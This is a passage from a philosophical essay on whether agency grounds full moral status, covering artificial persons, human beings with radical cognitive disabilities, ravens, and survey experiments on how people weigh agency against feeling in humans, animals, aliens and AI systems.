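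One could also doubt that HAL would be a full participant in accountability. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler argues that artificial moral agents without consciousness would differ from humans in their emotions as well as their status, and that this matters for relationships and responsibility. HAL could admit that it had broken a promise and try to put things right, but it couldn't feel guilty. If we blame people partly so that they feel what they have done, blaming HAL would lack part of its purpose. An account like Darwall's might then give HAL less than full standing, even if the account didn't require consciousness in general. But we don't usually think that people who rarely feel guilty have weaker rights.

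### Equal citizens and full moral status

Even if an artificial person were an equal citizen, it might not have full moral status. Political equality gives people standing in a particular society, including a vote and a fair share of its resources. A being's full moral status gives everyone, everywhere, a reason not to kill or use it. A tourist can't vote in the country she is visiting, but killing her there is just as wrong as killing her at home. So a being can have full moral status without being an equal citizen of the society it is in.

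It is harder to say whether equal citizenship implies full moral status, because a just society would give its citizens many of the protections that come with that status. It would forbid killing an artificial citizen for spare parts, for example. But Rawls designed his conception of the person to avoid disputed claims about what people fundamentally are, so that citizens who disagree about such claims can live together. Two citizens could both accept a machine as their political equal, even if one thought it mattered for its own sake and the other thought it was a trustworthy partner with no inner life.

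This limits what we can infer from *Artificial Persons*. One of its main arguments is that a political conception can't require sentience, because reasonable people disagree about sentience. But reasonable people also disagree about whether beings without sentience matter for their own sake, so a political conception can't declare that they do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that we can't choose whether to give persons the respect they are due. This claim is plausible if persons have full moral status, but it goes further than showing that Rawls's definition covers a machine. They acknowledge that Rawls didn't intend the definition as a general account of moral status, though they think rational autonomy has deep moral importance outside his theory too.

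### Protection and responsibility

Moral agency also may not be the right kind of property to explain protection from harm. It clearly helps to explain whom we may blame, but it is less obvious why being open to blame should make it worse to kill someone.

A man with no conscience may know what he wants from life, plan for it and make his own decisions, but never see other people's claims as reasons to act. Philosophers disagree about whether people with psychopathy are moral agents. Suppose this man isn't one. We might blame him less for what he did, and have good reason to keep him out of positions of trust. But most of us would still think it just as wrong to kill him for his organs as to kill anyone else. If we're right, he has full moral status without being a moral agent.

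The two moral powers help explain this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that a sense of justice equips someone to offer justifications to others, whereas a conception of the good makes someone fit to receive them. The man without a conscience can't be relied on to justify himself to us, but he has his own life to lead, and using him for our purposes would take it over. On this reading, his conception of the good explains why he should be protected, and a sense of justice would explain why we could trust or blame him. Rawls requires both powers because he is asking who can cooperate as an equal citizen, which is a different question from whom we may not kill.

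Someone might reply that protection has to be reciprocal, so people who can't respect others have no claim to respect, but this seems too harsh on someone who has never harmed anyone. More plausibly, people can lose some of their protection through what they do, as when it becomes permissible to kill a murderer in self-defence. Moral agency would then help explain how people forfeit protection, but not why they had it.

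Quinn's view supports the man's full moral status better than Darwall's or Rawls's, because it requires only a will. The man can refuse an operation even if he doesn't care about anyone else's refusals. But the view does little to support full status for the raven, which has desires and acts on them but can't consider how it wants to live, revise its aims or give its consent. If full moral status requires those abilities, it takes more than pursuing goals but less than moral agency, and newborn babies, who also lack those abilities, don't have it.

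## The test of human beings with little or no agency

Most people believe that killing a newborn for her organs would be just as wrong as killing her mother. They believe the same about an adult whose cognitive disability is so severe that he will never weigh reasons or make plans. If full moral status requires rich agency, these beliefs look false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for a disability that limits or prevents the development of abilities such as self-consciousness and practical reasoning, without assuming that any particular person has one. The philosopher Eva Kittay, who has written about raising a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, sees no reason to suppose that anybody has such a disability. McMahan replies that fetuses and infants develop these abilities gradually, so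 in some people development has very probably stopped before the abilities appeared. Even if he is right, it is hard to tell how much someone who doesn't speak can understand, and people tend to underestimate it.

### The argument from marginal cases

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains that philosophers first discussed such cases in order to defend animals, not to lower the standing of disabled people. If nobody may kill a disabled human being for a certain purpose, they asked, why may anyone kill an animal with the same abilities? Applied to agency, their "argument from marginal cases" runs as follows:

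1. Suppose a being has full moral status if and only if it has a certain level of agency.
2. If that level is high enough to exclude ravens and chimpanzees, it also excludes newborn babies and some adults with radical cognitive disabilities.
3. If it is low enough to include all these human beings, it also includes many animals.
4. So either some human beings lack full moral status or many animals have it.

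Most people reject both options. They think a surgeon may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult. But McMahan points out that nobody proposes killing a human being with similar psychological capacities, even to save several others. He thinks no one has yet reconciled these beliefs. Some philosophers accept that not all human beings have full status. Under Gewirth's principle of proportionality, those who fall short of agency have only partial rights, and under McMahan's two-tier view, they are below the threshold of respect.

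Step 1 combines the claim that full moral status requires a certain level of agency with the claim that this level is enough for it. If a baby has full status without rich agency, then rich agency isn't required, but it may still be enough. The woman in the office may have full moral status because she is a rational agent, and the baby may have it for some other reason.

According to claim B, even a raven's agency is enough for full moral status. Anyone who holds this claim already believes that ravens are our equals, so the second option in step 4 won't trouble her. Step 3 might seem to count against claim B because most people don't share her belief.

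In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) shares our doubt about tying protection to responsibility, and says that full status as someone whom others can wrong is "not some kind of reward for moral agency". This is persuasive about protection from pain, but less so about authority over one's own life, which a being can exercise only if it can make decisions.

### What a baby will become

We could say that full moral status belongs to everyone who can make plans and give consent, or who will naturally develop these abilities. This would include healthy babies but not ravens. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status answers that potential does matter in some cases, since people offer lessons and scholarships to children who could become great musicians. But the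 lessons are meant to develop the talent, and the children aren't paid as soloists while they are still learning.

A baby's potential helps explain why her death is such a loss, but full moral status is supposed to protect people regardless of how much they have to lose.

Potential also protects the wrong set of human beings. It leaves out babies with a fatal illness and adults with lifelong radical disabilities but includes early fetuses. McMahan compares these adults with fetuses late in pregnancy. Many people who think nobody may sacrifice the adults also think abortion can be permissible after the fetus becomes conscious. Yet some of the adults have cognitive capacities no higher than a conscious fetus's, and the fetus usually has far more potential. If potential were what mattered, the fetus would have the stronger claim to protection.

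We could try to include the adults by saying that someone has the potential to reason if she would do so in suitably different circumstances. But if the circumstances can be different enough, this definition also covers ravens, since some imaginable treatment might enable a raven to reason.

### Belonging to a rational species

Carl Cohen, who defends experiments on animals, says that membership in the moral community depends on the kind of being someone is, not on each individual's capacity for moral judgement. Human beings are of a kind that can make moral judgements, so he includes adults whose disabilities prevent them from doing so. He excludes rats because they are not of such a kind.

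Norcross replies by imagining a trial in the afterlife. Four of the five male defendants are guilty of crimes against humanity. The fifth is innocent, but the judge sends him to hell too, because guilt is the normal condition of the men in this trial. If a property is important enough to settle how we should treat someone, it seems strange to look at whether others in his group have it and ignore whether he does.

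McMahan's example of the Superchimps raises a similar problem. In it, scientists enhance the minds of some chimpanzees, and these Superchimps eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. This changes the norm for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in status without changing themselves. The entry on moral status adds that if the Superchimps became a separate species, a cognitively impaired Superchimp could have the same mind as an ordinary chimpanzee but a much higher status.

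Lloyd (2021) offers a human version in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*. Gene editing splits humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who differ only in whom they can have children with. By an extraordinary coincidence, the whole next generation of A-humans has a severe cognitive disability, and so do a few of the B-humans. If status depends on what is typical of one's species, the disabled A-humans have lower status than the disabled B-humans, which is hard to believe.

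Defenders of the species view can answer part of this, because they needn't define a species' norm by what most of its members are like. On their view, rationality would still be the human norm even if most human beings lost it. So the disabled A-humans would keep their status, and the ordinary chimpanzees wouldn't gain any by being outnumbered. But this makes it less clear what the norm depends on. It also doesn't help with the impaired Superchimp and the ordinary chimpanzee, who differ only in how a biologist would classify them.

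### Being someone's child

Kittay thinks that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, she understands a social relationship as "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices", not just as affection between two people. This helps with the worry that a disabled man would lose his status if his parents died or abandoned him, since an orphan is still someone's child.

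It is harder to explain why the relationship should matter to people outside it. A mother's neighbours may have a reason to let her protect her adult son, but perhaps for her sake rather than his. McMahan asks why an intelligent Martian, who belongs to no human family, should care about such ties. If the Martian has no reason to spare the son, the son doesn't have full moral status.

Kittay could reply that being someone's child is a fact about the man, which a Martian can recognise as well as anyone. But a raven is also another raven's child. If being someone's child matters only within human practices, we must again ask why those practices should bind a Martian. If it matters everywhere, the raven has some claim too, though not because it is an agent.

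### What might have been

Kagan thinks it matters what a being could have been. He calls someone who could have been a person a "modal person". Lloyd explains that modal personhood comes in degrees, depending on how different things would have to be for the individual to be a person. A man whose brain was damaged before birth would have been a person if not for one accident, so he is a strong modal person. Lloyd's dog Fido would have needed something like a gene therapy that makes dogs rational, so Fido is a very weak one.

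Kagan says the same about people whose disabilities are genetic, because a slightly different genome would have made them persons. This assumes that someone could have had a different genome and still been the same individual, which some philosophers deny.

Even if human beings with little or no agency could have had more, DeGrazia asks why their bad luck should give them moral status. Similarly, a man who would have become a surgeon if he hadn't injured his hand deserves sympathy, but his bad luck doesn't entitle him to operate.

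Misfortune does seem to distinguish the disabled man from an animal. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, describes a view he thinks most people hold, on which we judge how well a life is going by what the capacities typical of the species make possible. On this view, a dog with modest well-being may be flourishing, while a human being with the same well-being is unfortunate. But Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, point out that a painful experiment would harm the unfortunate human being no more than an animal with the same capacities. They also consider the principle that nobody may exploit another's misfortune, but argue that if using the man for experiments strikes us as exploitation, that is because we already think he has a right against it.

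Bauer and Svolba suggest that the thought "that could have been me" matters in another way. They imagine people choosing moral rules without knowing what their own lives will be like. A pharaoh who recognised that he could have been a slave would want rules that protected slaves. The choosers would likewise protect disabled human beings but not cats, because they could recognise themselves only in the human beings. This gives a reason to care about what might have been. However, like the six people choosing a rule for an emergency, these self-interested choosers might give the disabled man the same rights as everyone else without protecting anyone as strongly as full status requires.

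Lloyd thinks everyone who ranks humans above animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on actual capacities, some human beings rank far below others. If it depends on something else, such as species or what the individual might have been, that basis may be too remote from the individual's actual capacities for us to see why it matters. Kagan's view may not give the disabled man full status anyway, since, as Lloyd presents it, it only brings his status closer to a typical human being's than to a dog's.

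### The capacity to care

Another response is to set a less demanding requirement. Jaworska argues that the capacity to care is enough for full moral status, though perhaps not necessary. Caring about something is more than wanting it. Packard, in *Marginal Agents*, discusses Jaworska's view that caring about something involves being emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, but doesn't require reflecting on oneself. A three-year-old who is frightened when her brother falls and happy when he gets up cares about him, even if she has never asked whether she should. Many people with Alzheimer's disease can also care.

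Jaworska supports her view with conflicts between different stages of one life, such as when parents could make a small child miserable for several years so that she would be somewhat happier as an adult. We may think this would be unfair to the child even if her life as a whole went better, which suggests that her present concerns have a claim of their own. But we might also hesitate to make a puppy miserable for the sake of the dog it will become. And even if the child has a claim to fair treatment within her own life, it would take further argument to show that nobody may kill her to save others.

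If Jaworska is right, full moral status requires much less than rational agency. Her view still doesn't support claim B, because an agent can pursue goals without caring about anything. A raven that hides meat, for example, may only want to eat it later. A raven that grieved for its mate would have a better case for full moral status, but because of its grief rather than its pursuit of goals. Her view also leaves out newborn babies if they can't yet care.

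### The baby and the dog

Jaworska and Tannenbaum developed an account that does cover babies. It starts from how people learn by doing. A beginner learning the piano reads a few notes slowly and presses the keys one at a time. In their view, this is already an incomplete form of piano playing, not just bad playing, because the aim of mastering the instrument guides it. A cat that happened to press the same keys wouldn't be playing at all.

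Suppose a baby and a dog can do roughly the same amount on their own. When the baby's father smiles, she smiles back, and he smiles again. This game is an early part of bringing up someone who will one day follow rules and act for reasons, so Jaworska and Tannenbaum count the baby's smiling as an incomplete form of practical reasoning. They argue that if the full capacity for reasoning raises a being's moral status, the capacity for this incomplete form should too.

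The dog doesn't qualify because it fails two conditions. It must be reasonable for the carer to aim to develop sophisticated abilities in the learner, and what the learner does must be a feasible means to that aim. A dog can flourish completely without ever reasoning, and teaching it to give a paw won't enable it to reason.

Adults who will never reason are a harder case. Their carers can't reasonably aim to make them reasoners, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum say the carers can use that goal as a standard for choosing the next best aim. A carer may do this because reasoning is part of a flourishing human life. The account still leaves out people who can't imitate reasoning in any form.

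Unlike Kittay's view, this account doesn't require an actual relationship. An abandoned baby still has the capacity to learn in this way, just as a squash player without an opponent still has the ability to play. Because the capacity belongs to the baby, it gives everyone a reason to protect her.

In *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Timmerman and Fischer (2019) object that these accounts rely too much on what counts as flourishing. They imagine Anomaly, a girl who looks and behaves like a human child but whose DNA makes her the first member of a new species. She will never develop beyond the mental level of a two-year-old. If flourishing depends on what is normal for one's species, learning to reason isn't part of hers, so on these accounts she has a lower moral status than a human child with exactly the same abilities.

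Flourishing might depend instead on an individual's own genetic potential. In reply, Timmerman and Fischer imagine a puppy called Briefly. A scientist edits its genes so that it could grow up to be a person, then changes them back an hour later. It is hard to believe that an hour of potential should raise Briefly's status for life. This version also implies, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum recognise, that two equally disabled babies could differ in status because only one ever had the genetic potential to reason. These objections weaken the account of lifelong disability more than the account of healthy babies, whose parents can teach them to reason.

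Even if we set the objections aside, the account doesn't establish that the baby has full moral status, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum admit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They assume that complete sophisticated capacities are enough for full status, and argue that incomplete ones give the baby a higher status than the dog. They leave open whether the baby's status is full or somewhat less.

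If the dog's protection is 10 and the woman's is 100, the account implies only that the baby's is above 10, so it might be 15, 60 or 100. If saving one person justified killing the dog, and only saving a thousand justified killing the woman, the account would not rule out killing the baby to save two. Jaworska and Tannenbaum surely don't want that result, but to avoid it they need to explain why an incomplete capacity should bring complete protection. Sometimes it brings only partial privileges. A learner driver may drive with an instructor beside her, which a non-driver may not do, but she can't yet drive alone.

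The same kind of gap separates claim A from claim B. An argument that agency gives the raven more status than a thermostat doesn't establish how much more. We also can't close the gap by calling the raven's food-hiding an incomplete form of planning for the future. On Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account, simple behaviour counts as an incomplete form of a sophisticated ability only if it is guided by the aim of developing that ability, and nobody is bringing the raven up to be a rational agent.

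### The same abilities in a raven

We can imagine a disabled man who wants biscuits, knows which cupboard they are in and goes to get them, but can't reflect on what he wants. Unlike the woman who reached absent-mindedly for a biscuit, he has no unused capacity for judgement that could explain his protection, so he provides the comparison we lacked. If his abilities and feelings exactly match a raven's and give him full moral status, the raven must have it too.

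A man with little agency might have full moral status for reasons other than his abilities and feelings, such as being human or being someone's child. We could then infer nothing about a raven's status from his. Even if his abilities and feelings do explain his status, agency may not be what matters, since a newborn baby has much less agency than he does and most people think her status is just as high. So the comparison might support full moral status for a raven that has feelings, but not for an agent that has none.

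We could also make our views consistent either by raising the raven's status or by lowering the man's. McMahan thinks we should mostly revise our beliefs about animals. He argues that people who campaign for the rights of severely disabled human beings should become vegetarians, because the pleasure of eating meat is trivial compared with the risk of doing a serious wrong. This is a good argument against killing animals for food, but it doesn't establish that they have full moral status.

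We may have practical reasons to treat the man and the raven differently even if their abilities are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disability suggests a strong presumption that every human being has full status, because people often underestimate what disabled people can do, and wrongly denying someone full status is a terrible harm. Speaking and responding to disabled people as fellow members of a moral community also helps them develop. According to the entry, the case for this presumption would weaken if we could measure abilities accurately, and many people will find it troubling to base anyone's rights on a presumption that could weaken in this way.

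### Refusing the comparison

Some philosophers, such as Kittay, think we shouldn't compare disabled people with animals at all, because the comparisons are unnecessary and offensive. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we are more certain that all human beings are equal, and superior to other animals, than of any argument against this. Such certainty would be a good reason to keep looking for a mistake in such an argument, but it can't settle the matter on its own, because people have been just as certain of beliefs that turned out to be prejudices.

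Johnson (2021), in *Shifting the Moral Burden*, objects to making anyone pass a test in order to matter. Until a few decades ago, doctors denied that premature babies felt pain, and the babies couldn't prove otherwise. Johnson would rather start from the responsibilities of moral agents. This is a useful warning about the burden of proof. But moral agents still have to find out what they owe to ravens and to babies, and it is hard to see how they could do so without asking what ravens and babies are like.

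Other critics think the argument misunderstands how we recognise one another. *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* argues that we normally identify a creature as a person before we look for properties such as self-consciousness. We respect a baby, for example, without first checking what she can do. Philosophers such as Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall add that "human being" is not just a biological term. Learning what a human being is includes learning that human beings have names and that we don't eat them, even when they are dead. On this view, the disabled man's status doesn't depend on any property beyond his being human, so finding a property he shares with a raven wouldn't show that the raven has the same status.

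Bernard Williams argued that human beings can only judge the world by human concerns, because the universe has no point of view. He thought favouring humans is quite unlike racism, and people appeal to our common humanity when they oppose racism.

Norcross raises a difficulty for anyone who bases status on sympathy. He imagines a birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability and green skin, and prevents any emotional bond between parents and child. If status depended on sympathy, these children would have a lower status than other disabled children. Diamond and Mulhall can give a better answer, that a green child is still a human being and that anyone who feels nothing for her has failed to see this. But they still have to explain what that person has failed to see, without appealing to any of the child's abilities.

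Critics of the comparison also have to allow for strangers who aren't human. If a Martian landed and asked us not to kill it, we could hardly reply that our concept of a human being didn't cover it. Mulhall describes the concept of a person as an outgrowth of our concept of a human being, so we could perhaps extend it to the Martian. A raven can't ask us for anything. To decide how far to extend the concept, the critics would have to consider how people and ravens live together rather than compare the raven's abilities with the disabled man's.

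## Experiments on how people weigh agency and feeling

Many arguments about moral status start from assumptions about what most people believe. Kagan expects his readers to find it absurd to put out expensive cheese for mice, and the disabled man is a problem for agency views only because most people think nobody may sacrifice him. Psychologists can test whether people do believe such things. They can also ask about imaginary beings, such as two aliens that are equally able to feel but differ in how well they plan, and see which one people favour.

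These experiments show different things depending on what participants are asked. People who say it would be wrong to kick a robot may think the robot matters at least a little. People who would rescue a woman before a raven give her priority, but perhaps only because she has more to lose. To find out whether people think a being has full moral status, we have to ask whether they would harm it for the sake of others, and few experiments include that question.

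### Minds that act and minds that feel

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a woman, a frog, a dog, a robot and God. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. Ratings of the mental capacities varied along two main dimensions. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while "agency" included self-control, memory, planning and knowing right from wrong. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

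The more experience a character seemed to have, the more painful people said it would be to harm it (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). Agency was a much better predictor than experience of who people thought deserved punishment for causing a death. Gray and Schein (2012) conclude in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies* that people tie moral rights to experience and responsibility to agency.

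If that is right, common sense gives little support to claim A, let alone claim B. But the correlations rest on only 13 characters, and respondents judged how painful they would find it to harm each one, not how wrong it would be. When respondents were asked whom to save from destruction, agency and experience both predicted their answers.

"Agency" in these surveys also means more than acting on one's goals. The surveys described desire as "longing or hoping for things", and people's ratings of it were more closely related to experience than to agency. This is the felt kind of desire that Kagan tries to leave out of his account of agents. So a low correlation between agency and reluctance to harm doesn't show that people don't care whether a being has goals.

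More recent surveys also find that feeling counts for more than agency. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, perceived sentience had the strongest relationship with moral standing. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 AI systems, and perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on how far they thought a system could be wronged. Agency still had an effect, which was stronger for AI systems than for other things.

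These surveys measure how much people think something matters, not whether they would sacrifice it. They also can't easily separate agency from feeling, because people tend to see more of both in the same beings. *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) describes experiments meant to separate them and concludes that each contributes independently to moral standing. For example, people thought it was more wrong to harm extraterrestrials that were more intelligent. But Sytsma and Machery use "agency" to mean "complexity of cognition and lifestyle", which comes in degrees. If people care about that, they probably don't think all agents matter equally.

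### Equal pain, unequal abilities

In *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues asked whether people favour humans for their mental abilities or just for being human. In one experiment, 250 Americans read about humans and chimpanzees with the same terminal illness and only enough medicine for one. In each species, the less capable patients acted on impulse and couldn't plan, while the more capable had some language, made basic plans and made their own decisions. The experimenters told participants that all the patients could feel pain equally.

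| First individual | Second individual | Save the first | Either is equally right | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable human | Less capable chimpanzee | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| More capable human | More capable chimpanzee | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Less capable human | Less capable chimpanzee | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Less capable human | More capable chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
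| More capable human | Less capable human | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
| More capable chimpanzee | Less capable chimpanzee | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% |

Species mattered more than ability, though ability had some effect. In a second experiment, some of the chimpanzees had human or superhuman abilities. When the chimpanzee was the more capable of the two, 53 percent of people saved the human and 29 percent saved the chimpanzee. This suggests that many people would not give Kagan's talking retriever the status he thinks it deserves.

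The more capable individuals in the first experiment could also feel grief and guilt, so people who favoured them may have been responding to their emotions. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, better separated cognitive ability from emotion. They told participants a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys "really smart", able to speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, and others much less so. All the people and monkeys in the story had the same capacity for emotion and pain. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save.

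The 64 American and 91 Spanish adults tended to save the smarter individual, whether the choice was between two people or two monkeys. On a scale from 0 (no overall preference) to 1 (everyone saved the smarter one), the American adults averaged 0.50 for people and 0.52 for monkeys. This is some of the best evidence that people give weight to agency when feelings are equal. But a monkey that can plan for next year has more to lose by drowning, so someone who thinks all monkeys have the same status could also save the smarter one. The Spanish adults also gave intelligence only limited weight, since they usually preferred to save five less smart people rather than one very smart person.

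It is surprising that so many adults favoured the smarter person, since two thirds of those in *Humans first* treated the more and less capable humans alike. The wording may partly explain the difference. The 2022 experiment let people say that saving either was "equally ethically right", while the only neutral option in the 2025 one was "cannot decide", which sounds more like a failure to answer.

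### Favouring one's own kind

People may strongly prefer saving humans without believing that humans have a higher status. In another of the 2022 experiments, Caviola and colleagues described the Atlans, an intelligent extraterrestrial species, and varied who did the rescuing. About 56 percent of people said a human should save a human before an Atlan, but only 14 percent said an Atlan should save the human first. Forty percent thought the Atlan should save its own kind first.

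Many people seem to think of species a little like families, and having a special reason to save a relative doesn't give the relative a higher status. So the 14 percent may be a better guide to how many people think humans have a higher status than Atlans. But partiality towards our own species doesn't fully explain why people put humans before animals. In another experiment, with 559 people, participants favoured humans over monkeys more strongly than over aliens with equally basic minds.

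The same experiment tested Carl Cohen's idea that an individual's status depends on what is normal for its kind. It made no significant difference whether a simple-minded alien came from a clever species or a simple-minded one. Cohen's view could still be correct, but he can't assume that ordinary people have it in mind when they protect disabled human beings.

### Reading feelings into behaviour

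People may also assume that an agent has feelings without being told that it does. In three experiments reported in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked 652 adults which of two groups of imaginary aliens they would save from a fire. One group always had ten members, and the other grew or shrank depending on each participant's choice. This gave a rough estimate of how many aliens of one kind people would trade for ten of the other.

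In the first experiment, some aliens kept a tool for later use and waited for fruit to ripen. People rated these planners about 11 points more conscious, on a 100-point scale, than aliens that didn't plan. By the end, people were weighing the lives of ten planners against an average of 13.6 others. Only 50 people took part, too few to reliably estimate how many other lives people treat as equal to those of ten planners. But the ratings suggest a general problem. If people are told that a creature hides food for tomorrow and they want to protect it, they may be assuming that it is conscious.

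In the second experiment, people gave more weight to an alien's ability to tell apart very similar shades of red than to its ability to recognise itself in a mirror, which Kantians might not expect. Ten aliens with fine colour vision counted for about as much as 16 without it, while ten that recognised themselves counted for between 12 and 13 that didn't. Yet self-recognition made aliens seem more conscious than any other ability did. An alien could recognise itself in a mirror without ever asking whether its desires were worth acting on, so the experiment didn't fully test reflective agency.

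### Artificial agents

Machines might provide a cleaner test, since many people doubt that they feel anything. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings each, and asked which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied randomly across 11 features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

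Participants were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a being if it was highly autonomous rather than not autonomous at all. Expressing emotions to a great extent added 22 points, and acting on moral judgements added 24. Autonomy here meant behaving without human control, which something can do without being an agent. "Intelligence", meaning the use of memory, learning and planning to achieve goals, is closer to agency. Having a great deal of it rather than some added 8 points, but no being was described as having none, so the experiment couldn't compare agents with non-agents.

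Participants also had to choose one being from each pair. Even someone who thought harming either was no worse than breaking a toaster had to pick, so the results concern relative wrongness, not whether machines matter at all. The descriptions mentioned only behaviour, so participants could assume that a machine that expressed emotions also felt them.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that moral judgement had a large effect because people find AI threatening and care more about machines that seem to mean well. If so, the effect may not be evidence that full status belongs to moral agents. *Cruel nature* reports a similar result for animals. In its four studies, people gave harmful animals less moral standing, whatever they thought of the animals' intelligence or capacity to feel. A wolf is no less of an agent than a sheep, and neither is a moral agent, so people may be rewarding good behaviour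 rather than recognising a capacity.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied agency and feeling more directly, in four experiments with 2,702 people that described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening. But the two were still hard to separate. In one experiment, telling people that an AI called Corion was sentient also raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Describing Corion as sentient made people slightly more inclined to think that considerations of justice applied to it, but had no clear effect on a separate measure of how they thought people should treat it.

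People's behavior may differ from their stated views. In the study *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with the language model GPT-4o. They could earn a small bonus by "harming" the model, which then vividly simulated suffering. Most participants doubted that AI systems can suffer, yet on average participants took the bonus in only 1.4 of the three rounds. They may think that a machine without feelings matters a little, or they may just dislike hearing something beg. The same worry applies to Kagan's imagined robots. Giving up a small bonus is very weak evidence of full moral status.

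### Harming one to save others

The experiments most relevant to full moral status test when people would sacrifice one individual to save others. Philosophers often think that common sense follows Robert Nozick's slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", meaning that we may kill one animal, but not one person, to save several others. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested this in ten studies with 4,662 participants.

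People found it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans, but they still had some objection to harming the animals. The objection was strongest for humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and objects. This seems closer to Kagan's own view, that animals have rights that are easier to override, than to Nozick's slogan. The order also doesn't seem to follow agency, since chimpanzees presumably plan better than dogs.

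Part of the difference arose because participants thought that animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But it remained even when the animals had greater capacities for thought and suffering than some of the humans. So if ordinary opinion is our guide, sophisticated agency isn't enough to give an animal the same protection from being sacrificed that a human has.

Questions about rescue can't replace questions about sacrifice, because people answer them differently. In the last of the 2022 experiments, with 249 people, some participants chose whom to help and others decided whether to harm a non-human to help a human. About 82 percent would help a human before a monkey, but only 57 percent would harm a monkey to help a human. For Atlans, the figures were 63 and 35 percent. Many people evidently think it is acceptable to help a human before another being but wrong to harm that being to help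 the human. Participants weren't asked whether they would harm one human to help another, so we can't tell whether they gave Atlans the same protection as humans.

Imagined sacrifices may also be a poor guide to real ones. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants believed that five mice would receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Eighty-four percent pressed it, but when experimenters only described the situation, 66 percent said they would.

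For claim B, the most useful experiment would describe an agent that pursues goals but feels nothing, make sure participants accept that it feels nothing, and ask how many lives would have to be saved to justify destroying it. None of the experiments above does this. Each leaves open whether the agent feels anything, describes beings that feel pain, or asks about something other than sacrifice.

### Should ordinary judgements count?

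Even if an experiment showed that nearly everyone would sacrifice such an agent to save one person, they might be wrong. Most of the samples consist of Americans paid to answer online surveys, and large majorities in many societies have accepted slavery. So an opinion poll can't refute claim B, but it can show that a philosopher who relies on common sense has misdescribed it.

Experiments can also weaken an intuition by revealing where it comes from, a possibility that Kahane and Caviola (2022) discuss in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* Suppose we deny that ravens have the same moral status as us because the idea seems absurd. If it would seem just as absurd for a raven that could reason as well as we do, then the raven's lack of agency doesn't explain our reaction, and Kagan can't use that reaction to show that status rises with capacity. These results seem to support Sebo's suspicion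 of our intuitions about animals. But people also favour the more capable of two monkeys, which a bias towards humans can't explain.

Children's judgments might help here because children have had less time to absorb their society's attitudes. In the 2025 study, children aged six to ten were less inclined than adults to put people before monkeys, even when the two were equally smart. The Spanish children also showed no clear preference for saving five less smart people over one really smart person. Few of us would conclude from this second result that adults have learned to overrate the number of lives, so the first may not show that adults have learned to overrate humans.
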